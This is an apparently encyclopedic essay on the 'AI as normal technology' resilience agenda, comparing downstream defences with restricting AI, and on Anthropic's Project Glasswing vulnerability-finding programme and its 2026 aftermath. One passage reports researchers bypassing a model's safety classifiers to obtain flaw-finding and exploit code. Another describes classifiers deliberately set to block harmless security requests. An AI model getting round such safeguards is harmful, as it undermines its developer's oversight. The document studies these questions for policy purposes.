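# Societal resilience as the policy agenda of "AI as normal technology"

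## What the resilience agenda proposes and why it prefers this to restricting AI

Societal resilience is a society's capacity to limit the harm from shocks, recover from them and adapt. A society has to build this capacity before the harm occurs. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), the term also refers to a policy programme. Its supporters want governments to strengthen institutions, protect the targets of AI-assisted attacks and gather better evidence about how people use and misuse AI. They mostly oppose the main alternative, nonproliferation, which covers policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. These include licences for developers, export controls on chips and bans on open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify).

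The fullest statement of the programme is *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They call AI normal because they see it as a tool whose large economic and social effects will take decades to arrive, and they think people can stay in control of it without drastic policy or a technical breakthrough. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean minor. The rival view treats AI as an approaching superintelligence, a system far more capable than humans that might escape their control. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, partly because so much about it is secret.

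### Invention, application and diffusion

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes invention, innovation and diffusion, which public discussion tends to treat as one process. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Innovation turns methods into applications. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use by people and organisations. It is the slow stage because firms have to change how they work and legislators sometimes have to change the law.

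Electricity is the model for how slowly a new technology can take effect. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained from it only after they rebuilt their plants around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in early figures on AI: in August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use made up between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes can kill. A tool from the health-software company Epic for predicting sepsis looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions relied partly on doctors having already begun treatment.

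If applications and diffusion lag this far behind methods, then benefits and harms arise mainly when people deploy AI rather than when a laboratory develops it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, describe a long causal chain between a gain in capability and an effect on society, with many points where people can intervene. They also warn against reading "normal" as "predictable". Few observers foresaw the popularity of AI companions or the harm that flattering chatbots have done to some users, while AI manipulation of elections, which many had forecast, had not materialised when they wrote. They take this as a reason to prepare for shocks in general and rely less on preventing the specific ones people have forecast.

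Slow diffusion is much less reassuring about crime than about jobs, because a bank that wants to use a new model has to retrain its staff and satisfy its regulators, while a thief does not. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which the Knight Institute published in May 2026. They explain that their case about misuse depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a given advance helps attackers or defenders more in a particular domain. The thesis's claims about labour markets and safety can therefore be judged separately, and the journalist Derek Thompson, to whom the essay replies, is not inconsistent in accepting the first and rejecting the second.

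### Why the main defences sit outside the model

AI developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, one part of what the field calls alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor think this protection has a built-in limit, and their example is phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to steal passwords. An attacker who wants to get into a large company might proceed like this:

1. A model scans social media profiles for personal information.
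2. The attacker picks out employees who have posted a lot of it.
3. A model writes each of them a personal, persuasive email.
4. The attacker uses the passwords that victims give away to get into their accounts.

A marketing department does much the same through step 3. The request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the person sells software or steals passwords. That information is only in the attacker's own program, which links the steps together. Narayanan and Kapoor reject giving the model much more context to judge intent, such as the user's private files or search history, because this breaks the principle of least privilege, an ordinary computer security rule that each program gets access only to what its task requires. A model with access to everyone's personal data would also be an attractive target for thieves.

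They therefore want the main protection at the attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker could enter or damage a system. For phishing, that means email filters, browser warnings about malicious sites, operating systems that block unauthorised access, and staff training. These are downstream defences, meaning they protect the place where an attack would land instead of changing the AI model, so they work just as well against emails written by humans.

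The phishing example makes the argument look a little stronger than it is. A persuasive email is harmless text, but it is hard to think of an innocent setting for step 4, and a model can refuse a request to break into accounts with stolen passwords. Some other outputs, such as detailed instructions for making a virus more contagious, are dangerous in a way that depends much less on context. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* records the argument that developers can stop such outputs most efficiently in the model itself, although it finds many of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticisms of that approach compelling. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want developers to give up on refusals, which they credit with reducing harmful output and slowing down casual wrongdoers. The disagreement is about whether to rely mainly on the model or on defenses elsewhere, and the answer could well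 differ between phishing and pathogens.

Another reason not to restrict AI capabilities is that defenders need them. For example, Google has added language models to its fuzzing tools, which find flaws in a program by feeding it unusual inputs until it fails. If developers made their models useless at finding bugs, defenders would lose that help, while determined attackers could train their own models. Narayanan and Kapoor extend the downstream approach to misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the intent of its developer or user, on the view that defending a power grid gives some protection whether the attacker is a person or an AI system.

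### What counts as resilience

The concept comes from Marchant and Stevens (2017), two legal scholars at Arizona State University. In *Resilience*, they sort measures for governing a new technology by whether they take effect before or after harm, and by whether they let the technology go ahead or hold it back. For each combination, they give an example of a technology that it suits.

| | Permissive | Prohibitive |
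|---|---|---|
| Before harm | Risk analysis (a new chemical) | Precaution (genetic modification of a flu virus) |
| After harm | Resilience (artificial intelligence) | Liability (an autonomous-car accident) |

Risk analysis estimates a danger from data and then reduces it to an acceptable level, which works for chemicals because laboratories can test them. Precaution holds a technology back until somebody shows it is safe. Liability makes those who cause harm pay for it, but fails when nobody can prove causation or when the company has gone bankrupt by the time the injury shows. Resilience lets the technology proceed and limits the damage. An electricity network's resilience to a storm depends on how few households lose power and how fast the company restores it. The tools of resilience include procedures, such as periodic reviews and laws that expire unless legislators renew them, and more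 tangible measures, such as stockpiles, redundant systems and kill switches.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI is poorly suited to methods that act before harm occurs, because nobody can establish most of its risks before deployment. They also broaden resilience to include lowering the chance that a shock causes harm in the first place. Such a shock might be the theft of a company's model or the sudden release of an open-weight model with a new offensive capability.

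Marchant and Stevens give this programme less support than their grid suggests. They put AI in the resilience cell because, writing in 2017, they considered the danger from superintelligence "diffuse and distant". But they also wrote that the case for precaution becomes much stronger when likely harms are serious and irreversible, giving tampering with flu viruses as an example. An AI system that helped someone do this would fit both the resilience cell and their case for precaution. They also wrote that a society may need less precaution on the condition that it has an effective resilience system in place.

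*AI as Normal Technology* sorts the measures themselves into four categories.

1. Broad societal resilience: protecting the foundations of democracy, particularly those that AI weakens, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
2. Prerequisites for good defence and good policy: research funding, transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, technical expertise in government, international cooperation, public understanding of AI.
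3. Measures that help regardless of how AI develops: early warning systems, defences against risks that researchers have identified, incentives for defenders to adopt AI, reporting of adverse events, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers.
4. Measures that help if AI is normal technology but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control: competition, including through open-weight releases; wide access to AI for defence; and polycentricity, meaning several regulators instead of one.

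All the measures in categories 1 to 3 count as no-regret policies, which help whichever forecast about AI proves right. Some are also evidence-seeking policies, whose main purpose is to produce information about AI use, risks and failures.

Unlike the others, the fourth category would make a superintelligence harder to contain. To contain one, a government would want only a few actors to hold powerful AI, so that it could watch them, and a single authority able to give them orders. Open releases put capable models into more hands, and polycentricity divides authority, whereas a free press or a reporting duty does neither. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this tension and advise governments to pursue the fourth category cautiously, for now, while improving their readiness to change course. That advice works for competition policy or the design of regulators but works badly for open-weight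 models, because no government can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

### The case against nonproliferation

The first objection to restricting access to AI is that the restrictions will not keep working. Many organisations publish their code, data and training methods, so the knowledge is already public. States and rich organisations can easily afford to train a leading model, and the cost keeps falling for everyone else. Criminals can ignore a licensing requirement, and surveillance of data centres becomes less practical as training gets cheaper. A government would have to keep tightening its restrictions to keep them effective.

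Kapoor and Narayanan compare restricting AI with nuclear nonproliferation, which required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and was enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They see no equivalent bottleneck in AI. Advanced chips come closest, and they regard US export controls on chips as a modest and defensible way to keep a lead in innovation, but a poor way to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading widely. They estimate that the gap between frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time) and what the public can get is a few months at most. Much of the dispute over open-weight models depends on this estimate.

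Restricting AI also has side effects. Having fewer suppliers concentrates power, and Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about people and companies using AI for their own ends than about AI escaping human control. It also creates a monoculture. If thousands of applications depend on one AI model, a flaw in that model exposes them all, just as worms spread across the world's computers in the 2000s because so many ran Microsoft Windows. Restriction is also a single point of failure. If someone leaks the model, or a rival learns to train its equal, a society that relied on restriction has no other defense. Safety research suffers too, because only the staff of a few companies have the deep access it needs.

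The brittleness of restrictions is a reason not to rely on them alone, but a government can restrict AI and prepare for its risks at the same time. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that nonproliferation draws attention away from downstream defences, which may be true, but the paper asserts this more than it shows it. A delay of a few months also has some value. In 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor allowed that voluntary evaluations before a model's release, done well, could tilt the balance toward defenders by giving them more time. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls the period between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability an adaptation buffer.

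The 2026 essay also tries to say when a government has gone too far. Thompson had called for "extraordinary" regulation without defining it, so Kapoor and Narayanan supply a scale with three criteria. An intervention is more extraordinary the more it

- restricts activity because of anticipated harm, before anyone has demonstrated the harm, above all when less restrictive alternatives exist;
- limits the liberty of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the makers of a tool that others misuse;
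- bypasses normal government, through emergency declarations or executive orders.

An intervention need not meet all three, but the more it meets, the stronger the justification it needs. The history they cite is mixed. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalised putting any description of bomb-making on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower version. The US government restricted encryption software for years, until court rulings and executive action rolled back the controls. Encryption later made online banking possible. But they also mention dynamite, after which Americans accepted a lasting growth in state surveillance.

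Kapoor and Narayanan themselves recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A legal duty to screen would meet two of the three criteria, because it would act on anticipated harm and burden companies and customers who have attacked nobody. A licensing law for AI models that Congress had debated and passed would meet the same two. The difference is that DNA screening is cheap and narrow, while model licensing is neither. That judgement seems right, but it comes from weighing costs case by case, which the criteria do not do.

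The 2026 essay explains why governments have not already built resilience. Doing so requires legislators to find money, agencies to cooperate, and someone to pass warnings quickly to thousands of hospitals, schools and utilities. The essay acknowledges that the US federal government is not known for competence at this. Restricting a handful of AI companies needs only the executive branch, and it is morally satisfying because the burden falls on the firms that create the risk. The essay still prefers resilience and wants to repair normal policymaking. A sceptic can reply that both policies should be compared as governments would really carry them out, and that resilience might then amount to very little. The essay partly accepts this objection, warning that if policymakers fail to invest in resilience, events will force them into extraordinary measures that are more onerous and less effective.

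### Whether ungrounded probabilities can justify a restriction

Much of the pressure to restrict AI comes from estimates of the chance that it will cause human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that neither induction nor deduction can support such estimates. Insurers can use induction to price car accidents because they have records of similar events, but no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough. Deduction requires a reliable model, such as the physics that links an asteroid's size to the damage it does, and no such theory exists for AI. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and their estimates vary widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38%.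 The AI expert at the 75th percentile estimated 12%, at least a hundred times the estimate of the forecasting specialist at the 25th percentile.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a forecaster's track record cannot validate an estimate of catastrophic risk from AI, because it would not reveal a habit of reporting one-in-a-million risks as one in a hundred. Suppose forecaster F always knows and reports the true probability of an event, while forecaster G also knows it but never reports less than a floor ε, say 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only a fraction ε of events. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, G's average penalty on those events is of order ε, so over all events it is of order ε². The random variation in the average score over N forecasts is about √(0.1/N), so detecting the penalty requires N of order 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million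 forecasts for a floor of 1%. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it requires N of order 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If nobody can ground the probability estimate, nobody can justify to a developer or user of open models why they should give them up. The 2025 essay also calls a risk speculative when the true risk might be zero and research could find out. For example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but the true answer was either yes or no, and further measurement settled it. The essay classes catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, but not nuclear war.

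The criticism of existential risk estimates is strong, but its policy implications are less clear, because declining to restrict AI also rests on a contested estimate. The 2024 essay ends by claiming that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to *increase* existential risk. If there is no reference class and no theory for estimating the size of that risk, it is hard to see how anyone could be confident about whether a policy would raise or lower it. A year later, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the consequences of policy choices, including inaction, are uncertain in both direction and magnitude, which is in tension with the 2024 claim.

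"AI as Normal Technology" argues that policymakers should prefer measures that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. The first three categories of resilience measures pass this test. Nonproliferation fails because it does damage if AI is normal technology. Open model releases also fail because, by the paper's own account, they could do damage if AI is not normal technology. The paper's preference for open releases over nonproliferation therefore depends on its belief that AI will most likely be normal, which it presents as a median expectation and declines to quantify.

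They also use the burden of proof as a tie-breaker. A footnote to the 2024 essay places it on those who want to restrict freedom, so possible overestimates of risk need scrutiny and, for that discussion, possible underestimates do not. Many people will find that a sensible default for a free society, but it is a moral principle and not evidence about how large the danger is. People who would suffer in an attack might also reasonably object to bearing a risk so that others can use a tool. *Radical Optionality*, a policy proposal that starts from equally deep uncertainty, points to the opposite error of delaying action because of uncertainty, which has its own risks.

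The argument is also limited to extinction and loss of control over AI. Cyberattacks and disease outbreaks have a long record, and researchers can test how much a given model adds to an attacker's abilities. A government that restricted a model because testers had watched it break into hospital networks would not need to estimate the odds of human extinction. For these risks, the choice between restriction and resilience has to depend on evidence about attack and defence.

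### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), who are friendlier to restriction, offer a useful way to sort that evidence in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They define adaptation as changes in society that reduce the harm done by a given AI capability at a given level of spread. They describe a causal chain with five links: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to a wider impact. Measures aimed at the first two links modify capabilities or access to them. Adaptation targets the other three and takes a different form for each.

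| Form | What it tries to stop | Phishing at an arms manufacturer | Cyberattack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | The harmful use | Make staff names and contact details hard to find | International agreements to prosecute attackers; better detection of intrusions |
| Defence | The initial harm, once the use occurs | Staff training, warnings about suspect emails, few people with access to secrets | AI tools that find and patch flaws; shared threat information |
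| Remedy | The wider impact, once the initial harm occurs | False documents on the server to mislead a buyer | Backup power for hospitals, repair plans, compensation |

Little of the work in the table falls to AI companies. Under this agenda, a hospital's backup generator counts as an AI safety measure, though it would be worth having even if language models did not exist.

Bernardi and colleagues base their case for adaptation on the falling cost of training AI models, which Narayanan and Kapoor also cite. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took at least $4.6 million in computing by one estimate. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. Rules that apply above a fixed level of capability will therefore cover ever smaller developers, and eventually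 perhaps individuals. But Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation a complement to restricting capabilities, and they recommend that companies release frontier systems in stages so that society has time to adapt. They define resilience as the capacity to repeatedly identify risks, choose responses, and carry them out while measuring whether they work. They doubt that this happens by itself. Societies took decades to act on the harms of smoking even after those harms were widely understood.

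### The restatement of November 2026

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which also announced a new non-profit research organisation, STABL. They call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology, and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to test for it. They still maintain that the pace of social change will depend more on people and organisations than on capabilities. Calling AI "transformative" is consistent with the 2025 essay, which classed electricity as both transformative and normal. Their tone towards institutions has changed more. They now criticise people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed points to defend against AI, and argue that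 institutions need serious reform to keep serving their purpose.

On safety, they favour a broad portfolio of defences, of which alignment is one part. They say resilience is "the most neglected component today" and must become central, but they give no spending figures to support the claim of neglect. Some private funding is planned. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* sets out plans to fund cybersecurity for organisations that cannot afford much of it, and covers protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures against outbreaks. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan could find no concrete action by the US federal government on transparency requirements, auditing or legal protection for safety researchers, although people on both sides of the argument about AI support these measures.

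## Project Glasswing and giving defenders a powerful model first

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic put part of the resilience agenda into practice, though by restricting access to its new general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model had turned out to be unusually good at finding flaws in software and working out how an attacker could use them. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it did not plan to release the model to the public. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it would first give selected organisations access so they could secure their own software.

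Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, which let them scan their own code and open-source code, which anyone can read and reuse and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) the model read and $125 per million it wrote. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations and promised to report publicly within 90 days.

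On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Many came from industries with little representation in the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. In October, Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a larger programme with three tiers of access that security professionals can apply to join.

### Why automated flaw-finding might favour defenders

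Software companies have an advantage over the people who attack them. They can search their own code before they ship it, as often as they like, with the help of the people who wrote it. Once they fix a flaw and users install the fix, attackers can no longer exploit it. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on this advantage when they argue that making models useless at finding bugs would hurt defenders. Anthropic relied on it too when it said that Glasswing could help give defenders a "durable advantage". But whether cyber conflict favours defenders is far from settled. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a literature review, collected nine arguments that it favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders.

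The advantage helps defenders only if the supply of flaws is finite, fixes are quick, and developers fix serious flaws faster than new code adds them. A better flaw-finding tool speeds up fixing only if somebody has time to write the fixes. It can also reduce the number of flaws added, if developers run it on new code before release.

Attackers may need only one flaw, so even a shrinking supply can be enough for them. Suppose an attacker has found *k* of the original flaws at random and developers have fixed a fraction *p* of all the original flaws. The chance that at least one of the attacker's flaws still works is about 1 − *p*ᵏ. If the attacker has found ten flaws, that chance is 65% when developers have fixed 90% of the total and about 10% when they have fixed 99%. In this simple model, most of the benefit comes only when developers have nearly finished.

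Assuming that attackers and defenders search for flaws at random is probably too pessimistic. If they use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, so the ones defenders fix are the ones attackers would have found. This overlap is the best argument for giving defenders a model first. But it also means that the flaws a model has found and nobody has fixed are roughly those an attacker will find with the next model of equal ability.

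### What the partners and Anthropic found, and what got fixed

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). In about six weeks, its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. The Mozilla figure is the most useful because it counts fixes. Anthropic did not say how many of the more than 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed overall.

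Much more detail is available on open-source software, which Anthropic searched itself. By 22 May it had scanned more than 1,000 projects and had 23,019 candidate flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those and found that 91% were real and 62% deserved the rating. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers. The maintainers had patched 75 of them.

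Anthropic keeps a public dashboard of the open-source work, covering flaws of all severities. Coopersmith (2026) preserved the May figures for reports and patches in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to a security mailing list. Anthropic (2026) last updated its figures on 2 November.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
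| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected by the reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reports without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports with a patch doubled between the two dates, but the backlog tripled. Reports rose by about 3,500 and patches by about 530, so reports arrived more than six times as fast as fixes. The number of reports that actually arrived was somewhat higher, because Anthropic removed duplicates from the November totals (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

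Some of the backlog is less alarming than it looks. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the November reports without an outside check, so they may contain false alarms. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and the industry normally allows them 90 days before anyone publishes the details. But waiting does not explain all of the backlog. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's ledger of individual flaws about five months into the programme. By his figures, maintainers had by then received about 2,300 reports that Anthropic had not withdrawn. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for those reports, nearly three quarters of the reports had no known fix some two months after his count.

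There are too few people to check, report and fix the flaws that the model finds. Anthropic has to pay experts to check them, and it had more confirmed flaws than it could report. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were overloaded, and some asked it to slow down. In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. But the programme was only six weeks old and most of the reported flaws were still open, so the average could include only those that were fixed quickly.

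Companies that repair their own code patch flaws much faster than open-source maintainers do. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a commercial tool built on a weaker model that anyone can buy, its customers patched more than 2,100 flaws. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. The maintainers' slow patching fits the "normal technology" thesis, which predicts slow absorption, but it also weakens the case for relying on defence.

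Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, found other problems in the records. The ledger showed 202 fixed flaws when the dashboard showed 421. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. In 18 cases, somebody had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. That is bad for Anthropic's efficiency but mildly encouraging for the theory, since it suggests that independent searchers do find the same flaws. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier was harsher, complaining in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures whose details it withheld. Anthropic has published more since then, but its largest announced number, the partners' 10,000 flaws, remains the hardest for outsiders to check.

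None of these figures measures how many flaws new code adds, so nobody can tell whether the total is falling. Many partners now run Mythos Preview on software before they release it, which ought to help.

### Epoch AI's review of how much the model added

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI in June 2026, reviews the public evidence. It distinguishes vulnerability discovery, which is finding a weakness in a program, from exploit development, which is turning a known weakness into a working attack. Anthropic's announcement had joined the two together.

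Epoch AI found a real jump in exploit development. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test this ability, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one the partners received. The British government's AI Security Institute also found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

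The gain in discovery was less clear. Epoch AI found that public records of high and critical flaws at 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But spending on the search had also risen sharply, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic alone, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The startup AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is probably easier than finding it in a large codebase, so that comparison may overstate the small models' ability.

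The best counterexample is curl, a widely used code library for transferring data. Its maintainers had already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview reported five flaws: three were false alarms, one was a harmless bug and one was a real but low-severity vulnerability. The lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that the new model found more than earlier tools had. This result counts against Anthropic's claims for the model but supports the company's theory, because it suggests that a well-searched program can begin to run out of flaws that current tools can find. In Firefox, however, a stronger model found ten times as many flaws as its predecessor, so a later model may find flaws in a program where an earlier one found none.

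Epoch AI thought the practical gains in discovery were mostly fewer false alarms and better ranking of what mattered. Garrity's comparison with maintainers' ratings shows that the ranking was still poor, though it may have improved. A lower rate of false alarms is valuable when human checking is the bottleneck.

If older and cheaper models can already find many of the flaws, Anthropic did little to hide them from attackers by holding back Mythos Preview. Restriction makes more sense for exploit development, where the model was clearly ahead and attackers have the most to gain. Epoch AI concluded that if these abilities became widely available, organisations would have to patch much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks. How quickly they install patches is a separate and serious problem.

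### The release and withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic soon gave the public access to this class of model, releasing Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. On the same day, it gave a small number of Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Fable 5 came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model produces. When they detected a cybersecurity request, they blocked it and passed it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin.

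Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

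Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tested other models and found that weaker ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outside experts made the same argument. More than 125 security leaders, including Schneier, signed an open letter asking the White House to lift the order. According to *U.S. cybersecurity leaders to White House* (Nusca, 2026), they wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it.

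The resilience agenda predicts this harm, though the actual loss seems to have been fairly small. Fable 5 had refused most security work from the start, so the security teams that lost it mainly lost a coding assistant. Opus 4.8, which had been handling the blocked requests, stayed available. Mythos 5 was the serious loss, but only a few partners had it, and they had used it for three days. The order did not cover the older Mythos Preview, which was only modestly weaker. Cisco and the industrial-security company Dragos both confirmed that they still had it, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*.

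Organisations outside the United States had less access. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was invited to join Glasswing but then learned that it would not get access. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to what it called "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The approved partners were all American. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day, but Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other partners in the United States and abroad.

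Camille Stewart Gloster, a former US deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg in *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that the order further shortened the time left to build defences before attackers learned to make full use of such models. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that a particular flaw went unfixed because of those 18 days. There were too few people to check and repair flaws at the time, so a short break in finding more would have had little effect on the backlog. A ban that lasted a year or covered Mythos Preview would have been a much better test of the prediction.

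Some of the order's drawbacks remained after it ended. To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The order was extraordinary by at least two of the three criteria that Kapoor and Narayanan had proposed a month earlier, because the government acted on anticipated harm and burdened a very large number of customers who had not attacked anyone. Anthropic says that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set by statute.

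### Restriction that pays for resilience

Glasswing combines nonproliferation and resilience, which the resilience agenda treats as opposing policies. It keeps a model from the public, which is nonproliferation even if a company does it voluntarily, and uses the time to repair software, which is resilience. The think tank IAPS calls the arrangement a "differential access program" in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. It closely resembles the staged release that Bernardi and colleagues recommended.

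Glasswing fits poorly with the claim that nonproliferation draws attention away from defence, because the restriction came with money and a deadline for defenders and prompted organisations outside the programme to search their own code. The other half of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, that restrictions don't last, holds up better. A handful of unauthorised users gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and open-weight models may follow. A delay of that length is what Toner calls an adaptation buffer, and its value depends on how many repairs defenders finish before it ends. Mozilla used the time well, but defenders in open-source software had used little of it by November.

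Critics can fairly object that the programme favours large firms. The founding partners include some of the richest companies in the world. Two of them, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so they gained a head start on smaller competitors. Anthropic also chose the participants, which gives one company wide discretion over access to an important security tool.

The usual reply is that these firms maintain widely used software. When Mozilla fixes Firefox or Microsoft fixes Windows, a village school benefits even if nobody there has heard of Glasswing. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. If only 200 organisations can have the model, these are sensible choices.

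That reply works for shared software whose users install updates, but much less well for old or specialised systems, or for operators without security staff. Steve Blank argues in *Anthropic Mythos* that hardening at the top "does not trickle down" and that the long tail of other systems will stay unpatched for years. Anthropic accepts that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. Judging by the open-source figures, access also seems to be the wrong thing to ration most carefully, because maintainers already have more reports than they can handle and lack time and help. Anthropic's $4 million in donations comes to about $900 for each report that had no known patch in November.

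## Repairing PHP and internet encryption after AI found the flaws

A fix for a software flaw protects nobody until operators install it, and the time this takes varies widely. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use, published emergency fixes for two critical flaws, and operators around the world rushed to install them the same day. In December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their models had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Fixing these weaknesses requires moving to newer standards, and governments had allowed until 2035 for that move.

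### A flaw that PHP's developers had already noticed

The first sign of the PHP problem came in 2024, during the language's first external security audit in years. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer repairing one of the auditors' findings noticed a deeper fault in how PHP handles memory. Nobody could find a way to exploit it. The security team drafted several fixes, but each would have broken existing programs, created a new way to crash servers or required changes to many extensions that other people maintain. The team worked by consensus and could not agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation, a non-profit that pays some of PHP's developers, calls the delay "a structural failure".

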